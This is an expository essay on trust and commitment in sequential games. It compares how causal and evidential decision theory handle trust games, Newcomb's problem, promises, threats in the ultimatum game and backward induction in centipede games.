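# Trust and commitment in sequential games under causal decision theory and its rivals

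## The trust game and the rules for choosing in it

A trust game has two moves. One player chooses whether to help another at some risk to herself. If she helps, the other decides whether to return the favour. David Hume gave a classic example in the eighteenth century. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain if they worked together on each field in turn. But neither cares about the other, and each knows this. The farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first and hope for help the next day. He expects his neighbour to stay at home once the first harvest is in, so he stays at home himself. His neighbour treats him the same way, and both lose their harvests. Later philosophers, including David Gauthier, have often discussed the example.

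Thomas Hobbes had stated the general difficulty almost a century earlier in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). When people make an agreement with no government above them, he wrote, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after." He argued that words alone are too weak to restrain greed and ambition, so any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void.

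Hobbes's remedy was a common power strong enough to compel performance. Hume put more weight on future dealings, arguing that nobody will trust a person again if he breaks a promise. Both remedies change what the second performer stands to lose. The case is theoretically interesting because of what happens when neither is available.

### The game in numbers

A small game tree captures the farmers' problem. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, use one in which Peter moves first and Mary second, as a model of any exchange where one side delivers before the other. They call it the assurance game. Many game theorists use that name for a different game, so "trust game" is the safer label. It can end in three ways:

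| What happens | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| First mover stays out | 0 | 0 |
| First mover trusts, second mover repays | 1 | 1 |
| First mover trusts, second mover betrays | -1 | 2 |

The payoffs, with the first mover's listed first, are (0, 0) for no trust, (1, 1) for repaid trust and (-1, 2) for betrayal. Both players prefer repaid trust to no trust, but the second mover does best by betraying, which leaves the first mover worst off.

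The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player wants an outcome. Both their order and the size of the gaps between them matter. Suppose the first mover thinks that a trusted second mover would repay with probability p. Trusting then has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 - p) × (-1), or 2p - 1, which is more than the 0 from staying out only when p is above one half. If betrayal gave the first mover -9 instead of -1, p would have to exceed nine tenths. The analysis doesn't require comparing one player's utilities with the other's, so the second mover's 2 need not be "twice as much" as the first mover's 1 in any sense.

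A decision point, or node, is a place in the game tree where a player has to choose. The trust game has two. The first mover chooses at the start, and the second mover chooses only if the first mover trusts.

A strategy is a complete plan with a choice for each of a player's decision points, including points that play may never reach. The second mover therefore has a strategy, "repay if trusted" or "betray if trusted", even if the first mover stays out and the second mover never acts.

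A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative against a given strategy of the other player. The first mover's best reply to "repay if trusted" is to trust, which yields 1 instead of 0. The first mover's best reply to "betray if trusted" is to stay out, which yields 0 instead of -1. If the first mover stays out, both of the second mover's strategies are best replies, since both yield 0.

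Perfect information means that players always know where they are in the tree, so when the second mover chooses, she already knows that the first mover has trusted her.

To find a best reply, a player assumes that the other's strategy stays fixed while she varies her own. Fourny and colleagues accept that this assumption is intuitive, because later choices do not cause earlier ones, but they deny that rationality requires it. They argue that if the earlier player is good at anticipating, a later player may reasonably think that if she had been going to choose differently, he would have foreseen it and moved differently too. Much of the disagreement about trust games is over whether she should take this into account when choosing.

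### Assumptions of the base case

The players deal with each other only once, and nobody who might deal with them later learns what happened. This rules out Hume's remedy, which works only if a bad reputation would harm a player later.

No court or police force punishes betrayal, and the second mover forfeits no deposit by betraying. A fine for betrayal would lower the second mover's payoff below 2, which would make it a different game.

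Finally, the payoffs already include everything the players care about, an assumption people misread more than the other two. The second mover's payoff of 2 for betrayal accounts for any guilt, sympathy for the first mover or pleasure in being a person of her word. Hobbes named two things that could strengthen a promise, fear of the consequences of breaking it and pride in appearing not to need to break it, and he judged the second too rare to rely on. A second mover with enough of that pride would have a payoff below 1 for betrayal, so the table would not describe her. Decent people may well repay out of gratitude, but their payoffs would then differ from those in the table, so their behavior is no objection to an analysis of the standard game. Nor do the players have to be selfish, since the table also fits a second mover who wants the extra unit for her children.

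Both players also know all of this, and each knows that the other knows it.

### Two ways to weigh an act

Causal decision theory and its rivals agree in outline on the rule for choosing under uncertainty. For each act, a player lists the states the world might be in, multiplies the value of the act's outcome in each state by a probability, and adds the results. The sum is the act's expected utility, and the rational act is the one with the highest sum. The theories disagree about which probability to use.

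Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook treatment, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, starts with a student who reasons that she shouldn't study because she will have more fun if she doesn't, whether she passes her exam or fails. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chances of passing. Suppose that passing without fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun -8, passing with fun 5 and failing with fun -2. If she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she doesn't, the expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-8) = 0.1, and the expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (-2) = -0.6. She should therefore study. This calculation corrects her mistake by letting the probability of each state, passing or failing, depend on the act.

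That dependence can take two forms. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

EU_e(A) = P(S₁ | A) × U(A & S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × U(A & Sₙ)

Here A is the act under consideration, and S₁ to Sₙ are the possible states, exactly one of which is true. U(A & S₁) is the utility of doing A in state S₁, and the player must describe the states finely enough that each pairing of act and state settles everything she cares about. P(S₁ | A) is the probability of S₁ given A, which is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. An act scores well on this formula if the player would find it good news to learn that she was about to do it.

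Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

EU_c(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(A & S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × U(A & Sₙ)

"A > S₁" stands for the statement "if I were to do A, S₁ would be the case", and P(A > S₁) is the player's probability that this statement is true. CDT holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, in the sense that P(A > S₁) equals P(S₁) for every act A when the act has no influence on the state.

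Robert Stalnaker proposed this formula to David Lewis in May 1972. *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980) points out that an act can be evidence for a welcome state of affairs without helping to bring it about, and adds that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. Someone who acts on such evidence changes the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same.

Lewis later gave a version that averages over hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on acts. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that the main versions agree so long as there is a fact about what each act would lead to. When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no such fact. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is neither true that the coin would land heads nor true that it would land tails, both conditionals get probability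 zero, so the bet scores zero and Stalnaker's formula wrongly permits it. The trust game involves no chance, and each pair of strategies leads to one definite outcome, so Stalnaker's simple formula is enough.

### Newcomb's problem

In the student's case the two formulas agree, because studying is evidence that she will pass only because it helps her pass. They disagree in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that she would take that box alone.

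Suppose the predictor is right 95 percent of the time whichever way the player chooses, the figure in Schwarz's worked example, and utility is proportional to money. On the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box.

The causal formula does not use the predictor's 95 percent accuracy. The boxes are already packed, so let q be the player's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of q, however accurate the predictor is.

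Philosophers are still divided over this, with 39 percent choosing both boxes and 31 percent choosing one in a 2020 survey of the profession. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that those who left with a thousand could not have gotten a million. They also imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both whatever she saw, and it seems odd to reject advice that one knows a well-informed friend would give.

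The predictor can be another player, as Paul Weirich explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people choose at the same time, without contact. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. If the two are psychological twins, each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, but doesn't cause the other to do so. EDT can then favour cooperation, while CDT never does.

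### Acts and policies

The two theories disagree about how to evaluate an act. Another dispute is whether to evaluate acts or policies. An act is one move in one situation, such as taking both boxes now. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every situation the player might observe.

Suppose that the Newcomb player can settle her policy a week before the prediction, and that the predictor works by studying it. Her policy then causally influences what goes into the box. With the same 95 percent accuracy, CDT values a one-box policy at 950,000 and a two-box policy at 51,000, the same figures EDT gave for the acts. Once the box is closed, however, CDT again favours taking both. Causal decision theorists can accept this. Weirich notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational, because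 CDT judges an act by the player's circumstances, however they arose. But this means that a consistent follower of CDT would sometimes want, beforehand, to become someone who does not follow it.

A policy has much the same form as a strategy in a game tree, but the proposal to choose by policy is new. In the trust game, the act "repay" and the policy "repay if trusted" are easy to confuse because the second mover has only one decision point. She evaluates the act after the first mover has trusted her, when the only payoffs left are 1 and 2, but she evaluates the policy as if he might still stay out, so its value depends partly on whether he would trust someone who had it. The best-known case of this kind is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and can offer a driver only a promise of later payment.

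How far a policy can affect the first mover depends on how well he can detect it. Reading accuracy, written a, is the probability that an earlier player correctly predicts what a later player will do. At a = 1 he is never wrong, and at a = 0.5 he does no better than a coin toss. A high overall rate of correct guesses need not reflect skill at reading people. If nine in ten second movers betray, a first mover who distrusts everybody is right nine times in ten without being able to tell repayers from betrayers. The definition therefore requires him to recognise repayers with probability a and betrayers with the same probability.

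In Newcomb's problem, EDT values taking one box at 1,000,000 × a and taking both at 1,000,000 × (1 - a) + 1,000, where a is the predictor's accuracy. EDT therefore favours one box as soon as a exceeds 0.5005, so even a predictor barely better than chance can affect the choice. This calculation assumes that the player cannot see inside the opaque box. If she could, taking both would be better by $1,000 on either theory, and Schwarz notes that a follower of EDT would pay the predictor $500 to keep the contents hidden. A second mover in the trust game cannot avoid the equivalent information, because she gets to choose only after seeing the first mover trust her.

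## Why causal decision theory predicts that trust is refused

A second mover who follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats the first mover's trust as settled, because her act comes after his and cannot influence it. Given that trust, repaying is worth 1 to her and betraying is worth 2, so she betrays.

His reasons for trusting her make no difference to her choice. Perhaps he is an excellent judge of character and judged that she would repay. Her betrayal would then show that he had made a rare mistake, but repaying would not cause his judgement to have been right, and it would lower her payoff by one unit.

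The first mover's act, by contrast, does influence what happens next. Let q be his probability that she would repay if he trusted her. With the standard payoffs, trusting is worth q - (1 - q), so he should trust only if q is above one half. If he knows her payoffs and knows that she follows CDT, he can infer that she would betray, which makes q zero and trusting worth -1. He stays out and both get 0, although both would have preferred repaid trust, which gives each of them 1.

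This method of solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction. It doesn't always lead to a regrettable result. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz applies it to a game in which Row can stop at once, for payoffs of 2 to her and 3 to Column, or let Column choose between (1, 2) and (3, 0). Column would choose (1, 2), so Row stops. No other outcome is better for both players. In the trust game, another outcome is better for both, but players who reason by backward induction don't reach it.

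### The trust threshold

The figure of one half depends on the payoffs. Let G be what the first mover gains, compared with staying out, if the second mover repays, and let L be what he loses if she betrays. Trusting is then worth qG - (1 - q)L more than staying out. This is positive when q(G + L) is greater than L, so he should trust when

q > L / (G + L)

The threshold probability of repayment is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. According to James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, the sociologist James Coleman stated the condition for trusting in 1990 as qG > (1 - q)L, where q is the probability of repayment, G the gain and L the loss. The psychologists Evans and Krueger (2014), in *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, call the threshold ratio "risk" and gave participants games in which it started at either 0.25 or 0.75. A first mover who wanted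 to maximise his expected payoff would trust only if he were more than 25 percent confident of repayment in the first case and more than 75 percent confident in the second.

In a common laboratory version, the first mover can keep a sum of money or pass it on, the experimenter triples whatever he passes, and the second mover decides how much to return. Suppose he has $1 and must pass all or nothing, and she must return $2 or nothing. He ends up with $1 if he keeps the dollar, $2 if he passes it and she repays him, and nothing if he passes it and she doesn't. He stands to gain or lose $1 by passing it, so if he values each dollar equally, the threshold probability of repayment is again one half.

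People who dislike losses more than they like equal gains need more confidence in the other player before they trust. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (2026) gives a formula for an investor who hands over one unit, which grows to m units, and gets half of the total back if the other player is trustworthy. If he gives losses a weight of λ, the probability of trustworthiness he needs is λ / (m/2 - 1 + λ). When the unit grows to four, this threshold is one half for an investor who weighs losses and gains equally and two thirds for one who weighs losses double. When the unit doubles, repayment only returns his stake, so he would have to be certain of it. This correction applies to sums of money, but the -1 in the standard trust game is a utility, which already includes any special dislike of losing.

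The second mover's payoffs do not appear in the threshold. They matter only because they affect q, and if she is known to follow CDT, q depends only on whether betrayal pays her more than reciprocating, however small the difference. Evans and Krueger measure her "temptation" as the extra payoff from betrayal divided by the whole payoff from betrayal, which is one half in the standard game. If betrayal paid 1.01 instead of 2, temptation would fall to about 1 percent, but she would still betray, and a first mover who knew her payoffs and that she follows CDT would still stay out.

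### What the prediction adds to the decision rule

CDT alone does not imply that people refuse to trust. It is a rule for choosing given one's beliefs and desires, and it treats other players as part of the world those beliefs are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark that "there is no special concept of rationality" for situations that involve several agents. A first mover who is 80 percent sure of repayment expects 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6 from trusting, so under CDT he should trust.

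The prediction that the first mover will refuse to trust requires two further assumptions. First, the second mover must prefer the outcome of betraying to the outcome of repaying, all things considered. Second, the first mover must know both this preference and the second mover's decision rule.

Game theorists usually assume much more. In a standard analysis the payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. The trust game has only two moves and can do without most of this. The second mover doesn't need to know anything about the first mover's reasoning. If she expected him to stay out, his trust may surprise her, and she may decide that he is confused or reckless, but 2 is still more than 1. (In longer games, what a surprising move reveals about the player who made it can matter,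 and theorists dispute backward induction partly for that reason.)

The first mover doesn't need to be certain either. If he is 90 percent sure that she has the standard payoffs and follows CDT, q can be at most 0.1, far below the threshold. Doubts about her payoffs, or about whether she will make a mistake, affect his choice only through q. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) proves a similar result for a cooperation game in which neither player knows how altruistic the other is. All a player needs to know about the other in that game is the probability that the other will cooperate.

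### Second movers who prefer to repay

Suppose that the numbers in the trust game are amounts of money, and that the second mover also cares about what the first mover gets. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* models this by adding α times the first mover's payoff to the second mover's own. Repaying is then worth 1 + α to her, and betraying is worth 2 - α, because the first mover loses one unit if betrayed. She repays if α is above one half. At α = 0.6, for example, repaying is worth 1.6 and betraying 1.4. She follows CDT as strictly as the selfish second mover did, but she cares about different consequences.

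Guilt can have the same effect. *The Trust Paradox* (James 2001), a survey of economists' work on trust, includes several models in which guilt lowers a person's payoff when she exploits someone. In the standard game, repaying would be the better act if guilt lowered the payoff from exploiting by more than 1.

But altruism does not quite capture reciprocity, because an altruistic second mover would give up the extra money even if nobody had trusted her. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, separate the two by comparing a trust game with a dictator game, in which the second mover chooses between the same two final outcomes. Someone who shares in the trust game but sometimes keeps the money in the dictator game is responding to the trust itself.

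The wish to return a kindness may not explain why a second mover repays trust. Isoni and Sugden show that an influential model of kindness by the economist Matthew Rabin still predicts betrayal. In that model, a player's kindness depends on what he gives the other compared with what else he could sensibly have given her. A first mover who is sure of repayment sees himself as choosing between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Since (0, 0) is worse for both, (1, 1) is his only sensible option, and choosing it is neither kind nor unkind. The second mover therefore has no kindness to return, so she betrays. Isoni and Sugden imagine a worker who sees no reason to make a sacrifice in return for a generous wage, because her employer expects the wage to raise his profits. They suggest that repayment comes from a different motive, the wish to play one's part in a mutually beneficial practice as long as others play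 theirs. A follower of CDT can have this motive too, in which case her utilities depend on how an outcome came about as well as on who ends up with what.

James raises the worry that a theorist who changes the payoffs can explain any behavior by assuming whatever preferences would produce it. The worry is fair when the only evidence for a preference is the act it is meant to explain, but comparisons like the one with the dictator game provide some independent evidence.

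A first mover who is unsure what kind of second mover he faces may rationally trust. Suppose that everyone follows CDT, that 60 percent of second movers care enough about repaying to do it, and that the rest have the standard payoffs. If the first mover can't tell them apart, q is 0.6 and trusting is worth 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2, so he trusts, knowing that he will regret it four times in ten.

*On the Reliability of Trusting* explains where such a percentage might come from. James criticises earlier models for treating the probability of repayment as given. In his model, an employer picks a worker at random from a group whose members differ in how much they dislike breaking an agreement. A trusted worker does the agreed work if this dislike outweighs the effort she would save by shirking. The probability that she does the work is the share of the group for whom this is true, and it falls as the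 task gets harder. The size of the temptation, which makes no difference to a selfish second mover, therefore matters again, because a larger temptation will lead more of the moderately honest workers to shirk.

### Why a bare promise changes nothing

The second mover would like the first mover to trust her, so she might promise beforehand to repay. In the base case the promise has no effect, because once he has trusted her, repaying is still worth 1 to her and betraying is still worth 2. He knows this before she speaks, so q stays at zero.

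A promise to repay doesn't help the first mover predict whether the second mover will do so, even when he is unsure what kind of person she is. A selfish second mover gets 2 if he trusts her and 0 if he doesn't, so she has every reason to make the same promise as an honest one. If 60 percent of second movers would repay anyway and all second movers promise to, the chance that she will repay is still 60 percent after she promises.

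Talk is sometimes more useful than this. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that costless talk generally leads to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Suppose two friends want to end up at the same party, and one says she is going to party A. If the other believes her, he will go there, which gives her a reason to do as she said. In the trust game, if the first mover believes the second mover's promise and trusts her, she has a reason to break it.

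A promise can also matter if some people dislike breaking their word. Suppose 60 percent of second movers would lose more than one unit of utility by breaking a promise, but would betray if they had made none. Without a promise, q is zero. If everyone promises, q rises to 0.6 and the first mover trusts. He still can't tell who is honest, but the promise has changed what the honest ones will do. In *Cheap Talk is not Cheap*, Aghadadashli, Kirchsteiger and Legros studied a coordination game with some promise-keepers and found that free messages led to good outcomes more often than costly ones because players sent them more often. In such cases, players' own dislike of breaking a promise changes their payoffs, much as a court's enforcement would.

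### Threats and the ultimatum game

Threats raise a similar problem. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share, and if she rejects, both get nothing. They play once and care only about money.

Suppose he offers her $1. Accepting gives her $1 and rejecting gives her nothing, so under CDT she accepts. A proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $9. She might have warned him that she would reject anything under $5, but once he has made a low offer, rejecting it can't cause him to have made a better one. She would lose a dollar by carrying out the threat, just as the second mover would lose a unit by keeping the promise.

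Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, but the most familiar definition of a solution, Nash equilibrium, does not rule it out. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best replies to each other. "Offer $5" and "reject anything under $5" form one. He does best to offer $5 given her strategy, and she can't gain by changing her strategy given his, since she never has to reject an offer. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) explains that theorists introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium to remove cases like this. It requires the strategies to be best replies in the whole game and in every part of it that starts at a decision point, including parts the players never reach. Rejecting is not a best reply after an offer of $1, so the pair is not subgame-perfect.

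The subgame-perfect equilibria of the ultimatum game strongly favour the proposer. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) finds two in a version with 100 units. In one, the proposer keeps all 100 and the responder accepts any offer. In the other, he keeps 99 and she accepts any offer except nothing. Both are equilibria because a responder who is offered nothing gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses.

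The trust game doesn't require this stricter test, because the first mover stays out in every Nash equilibrium. If there were any chance that he would trust, the second mover's best reply would be to betray, and the first mover's best reply to betrayal is to stay out. The test matters for threats because a threat, unlike a promise, doesn't have to be carried out if it succeeds.

The two games also differ in who loses. A second mover who can't make a believable promise leaves both players a unit worse off, but if a responder can't make a believable threat, only she loses, and the players still divide the full $10.

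Critics of CDT think that the standard answer to the ultimatum game is wrong. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a responder who probably, but not certainly, accepts an unequal split. If she accepts $4 with probability 0.83 and $3 with probability 0.71, the proposer expects 6 × 0.83 = $4.98 from the first offer and 7 × 0.71 = $4.97 from the second. If she always accepts an equal split, a proposer who followed CDT and knew these probabilities would offer $5, because he would expect slightly more from it. Her disposition to reject low offers would therefore benefit her. But CDT compares the results of accepting and rejecting the offer she has actually received, and rejecting $3 would leave her $3 worse off.

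Similar cases occur in conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In Schwarz's version, a driver who swerves alone gets -1 and the other gets 1, while a crash gives each of them -10. A driver who knows his opponent is insane and will never swerve has to swerve himself. Schwarz also repeats a rumour that during the Cold War the CIA and the KGB each spread stories about their own leader's drinking or senility, to suggest that he might retaliate even when retaliation was pointless. A more ordinary example is a plaintiff with a worthless case who hopes for a settlement. The threat to go to trial is empty if a trial would cost more than the plaintiff could win. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, notes that paying costs early, or having certain motives other than money, can help make such threats credible.

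### The prisoner's dilemma, at once and in turn

According to James, the economist David Kreps introduced the trust game in 1990 as a one-sided variation of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two games are easy to compare if each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, and when only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets -1.

When the players choose simultaneously, neither act influences the other. Let q now be a player's probability that the other cooperates. Cooperating is worth q - (1 - q), or 2q - 1, and defecting is worth 2q. Defecting is better by 1 for every q, so under CDT a player who knows her own payoffs defects whatever she believes about the other player, even if the other is her psychological twin.

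Now suppose one player moves first and the other sees his move. The second player still does better by defecting, since she gets 2 instead of 1 if he cooperated and 0 instead of -1 if he defected. But the first player's best move now depends on how she would respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) lists four plans she might have: always cooperate, always defect, copy his move or do the opposite. If she would copy him, he gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he should cooperate. If he gives this plan probability q and otherwise expects her always to defect, cooperating is worth q - (1 - q) and defecting is worth 0. A follower of CDT, who never cooperates in the simultaneous game, will therefore cooperate here if q is above one half, the same threshold as in the trust game.

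Having the players move in turn can even restore cooperation completely if the second player has no temptation to defect. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. If they choose simultaneously, a hunter who picks stag over hare could gain 1 or lose 3, so each needs to be more than 75 percent confident that the other will hunt stag too. If they choose in turn, the second hunter sees the first go after the stag and joins in, because 4 is better than 3. The first hunter foresees this and hunts the stag.

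## Longer games, backward induction and reputation

The second mover in the trust game acts last, so she has nothing left to predict. In a longer game, a player may have to predict someone's next move from the one that person has just made, which makes backward induction much harder to defend. Most of the debate is about what theorists now call the centipede game, which Rosenthal (1981) introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. A player who continues loses a little if the other then stops, but gains more if the other continues too.

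### A three-move centipede

Three moves are enough to show the difficulty. Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use these payoffs:

| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops | 1 | 3 |
| Both continue, then Ann stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both continue, then Ann continues again | 3 | 5 |

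On her second turn, Ann would get 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she would stop. Bob foresees this, and he would get 3 by stopping and 2 by letting her stop, so he would stop too. On her first turn, Ann would therefore get 2 by stopping and 1 by letting Bob stop, so she stops immediately. Both players would have done better if the game had reached her second turn, whatever she did there.

Continuing is a kind of trust. If Bob continues, he risks losing 1 unit (falling from 3 to 2) for a chance to gain 2 (rising from 3 to 5). By the trust game formula, L / (G + L), he should continue if he thinks the chance that Ann will continue again is more than one third. Ann's first choice has the same threshold, since she risks falling from 2 to 1 and could rise from 2 to 4. Under backward induction, each player puts the chance of the other continuing at zero, so the game ends at once.

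### Beliefs about turns that never come

Those zeros depend on several assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for a three-move centipede: both players are rational, Bob knows that Ann is rational, Ann knows that Bob is rational, and Ann knows that Bob knows that she is rational. If Bob were unsure of Ann's rationality, for example, he couldn't be sure that she would take 4 rather than 3.

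Oddly, these beliefs concern turns that never come. If the argument is right, Ann stops immediately, so Bob never moves and Ann never gets a second turn. But she stops because of what Bob would do if he had a turn, and his choice would depend on what she would do after that. For the argument to work, Bob would have to keep believing that Ann is rational even after seeing her continue, which, according to the argument, a rational player wouldn't do.

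In *Grappling With the Centipede*, Rabinowicz (1998) distinguishes two expectations that the standard argument seems to need. The players must expect everyone to act rationally at every point that the game could in principle reach, and they must expect everyone to stay confident of this even at points that only irrational play could reach. Critics find both expectations unreasonable, because someone who has played irrationally for a while may well keep doing so, and the other player may well realize this.

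### What should Bob think?

Suppose Ann continues. If Bob knows everything Ann knows, he can work through the argument and conclude that a rational Ann would have stopped. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economist Philip Reny both pointed out that Bob cannot know that Ann has continued and still know that she is rational and has all the beliefs that the argument assumes she has.

Which belief he gives up makes a difference. He might decide that her hand slipped. One slip is no reason to expect another, so he still expects her to stop on her second turn, and he stops. Or he might decide that she is rational but has misjudged him. Perhaps she expects him to continue and plans to stop on her second turn and collect 4, so again he should stop.

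The third possibility is that Ann is not reliably rational, or at least doesn't reason the way Bob supposed. If r is his new probability that she will continue again, continuing is worth 5r + 2(1 - r) to him. This is more than 3 when r is above one third, and he should then continue.

But Ann can foresee this too. If she thinks there is more than a one in three chance of Bob reacting this way, she does better by continuing on her first turn and stopping on her second. Continuing would then be a rational first move, and Bob would be wrong to take it as a sign of irrationality. This is the backward-induction paradox. The argument that only stopping is rational depends on how Bob would react to Ann's continuing, and his reaction depends on whether he accepts that argument.

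Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, distinguish two of these reactions by separating a player's plan from what she does. A player reasoning by backward induction treats an opponent's surprising move as a one-off departure from a rational plan, while a player reasoning by forward induction looks for a rational plan that the move could be part of. Both kinds of reasoning lead Bob to stop in the three-move game, since no rational plan has Ann continuing twice. The paradox arises only if Bob instead doubts that Ann is rational.

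### The critics

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, applied the objection to a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Backward induction implies that both defect in the last round, whatever has happened before. Cooperating in the second-to-last round can't change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Pettit and Sugden found this implausible. Even if the players begin with a common belief in each other's rationality, neither can assume that they would still hold it after one of them cooperated. One might cooperate in the first round to signal that he is willing to keep cooperating, and the other might then copy his moves for a while.

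Their objection concerns belief, which can turn out to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that the objection wouldn't apply to common knowledge, because what is known can't turn out to be false. This saves the argument only for players who really have such knowledge. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* replaces the assumption that the players believe they will be rational in later rounds with the weaker assumption that they don't believe they will be irrational. It concludes that two initially rational players would decide always to defect. They may presume that they will act as they have decided, though later events could overturn the presumption.

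The economist Ken Binmore had raised similar doubts in 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he writes that a rational player doesn't deviate because of what she thinks would happen if she did. But a deviation would be evidence of irrationality, and the other players would be foolish to ignore it. Any adequate model of a player therefore has to allow for irrational as well as rational behavior.

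Binmore also thinks that theorists have been too quick to dismiss other equilibria. In one of them, Ann stops at once, but Bob would continue with probability one third if he got a turn. With the payoffs above, continuing is then worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 to Ann, the same as stopping, so it would be equally rational for her to continue. This is a Nash equilibrium because Ann can't gain by changing her strategy, and neither can Bob, who never gets to move. It isn't subgame-perfect, because Bob would do better by stopping if he were sure that Ann would stop on her second turn, but whether he can be sure of that is in dispute.

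### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's denial

The game theorist Robert Aumann answered the critics in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1994) by proving that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, they reach the backward-induction outcome. The theorem depends on a demanding condition he calls substantive rationality, which is that each player would act rationally at each of her decision points, including those she knows the game will not reach.

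Aumann (1998) later showed in *On the Centipede Game* that a weaker condition is enough for that game. It requires only common knowledge, at the start, that the players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. He proves this by finding the last point that play could reach under this condition. In the three-move game, it can't be Ann's second turn, because Bob would have known that she would stop there, leaving him with 2, and he would have stopped for 3. It can't be Bob's turn either, because Ann would have known that he would stop, leaving her with 1, and she would have stopped for 2. Play must therefore end at Ann's first turn.

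The proof is valid, but it leaves out what Bob would think after an irrational move. Binmore objects to this omission in such arguments. Whether Ann is right to stop depends on what she thinks would happen if she continued, so he distrusts any proof of her stopping that doesn't mention those beliefs. If she thought it likely enough that Bob would continue, stopping would be a mistake. Aumann can correctly reply that his assumption rules out a rational Ann continuing. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't help predict how players behave once somebody has surprised them.

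Robert Stalnaker, who proposed the simple formula for causal decision theory (CDT), denied that the general theorem holds. Halpern recalls in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* that, at a conference in 1998, Aumann stated that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Stalnaker then stated that it does not. Both were right, although they appeared to be using the same definitions.

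The computer scientist Joseph Halpern traced the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker to the word "would". Both counted a player as substantively rational if, at each of her decision points, she would choose rationally if she reached it. According to Halpern, Aumann judged that choice by what the player knows in the actual situation, in which she may never reach that point, while Stalnaker judged it by what she would believe if she did reach it, after revising her beliefs to account for the surprise.

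The difference is clear in a game with the same order of moves as before, but where Ann and Bob always get equal payoffs, so their interests coincide. They each get 2 if Ann stops on her first turn and 1 if Bob stops on his. If Ann gets a second turn, they each get 0 if she stops and 3 if she continues. By backward induction, both should continue throughout and get 3 each.

Suppose that Ann stops at once and that Bob was certain she would. If she had continued, he would have concluded that he didn't understand her and worried that she might choose 0 over 3 on her second turn. He would therefore have stopped and taken 1. Ann knows this, so she is right to take 2 at the start. Both players are rational in Stalnaker's sense at every point, and this can be common knowledge, but they don't reach the backward-induction outcome.

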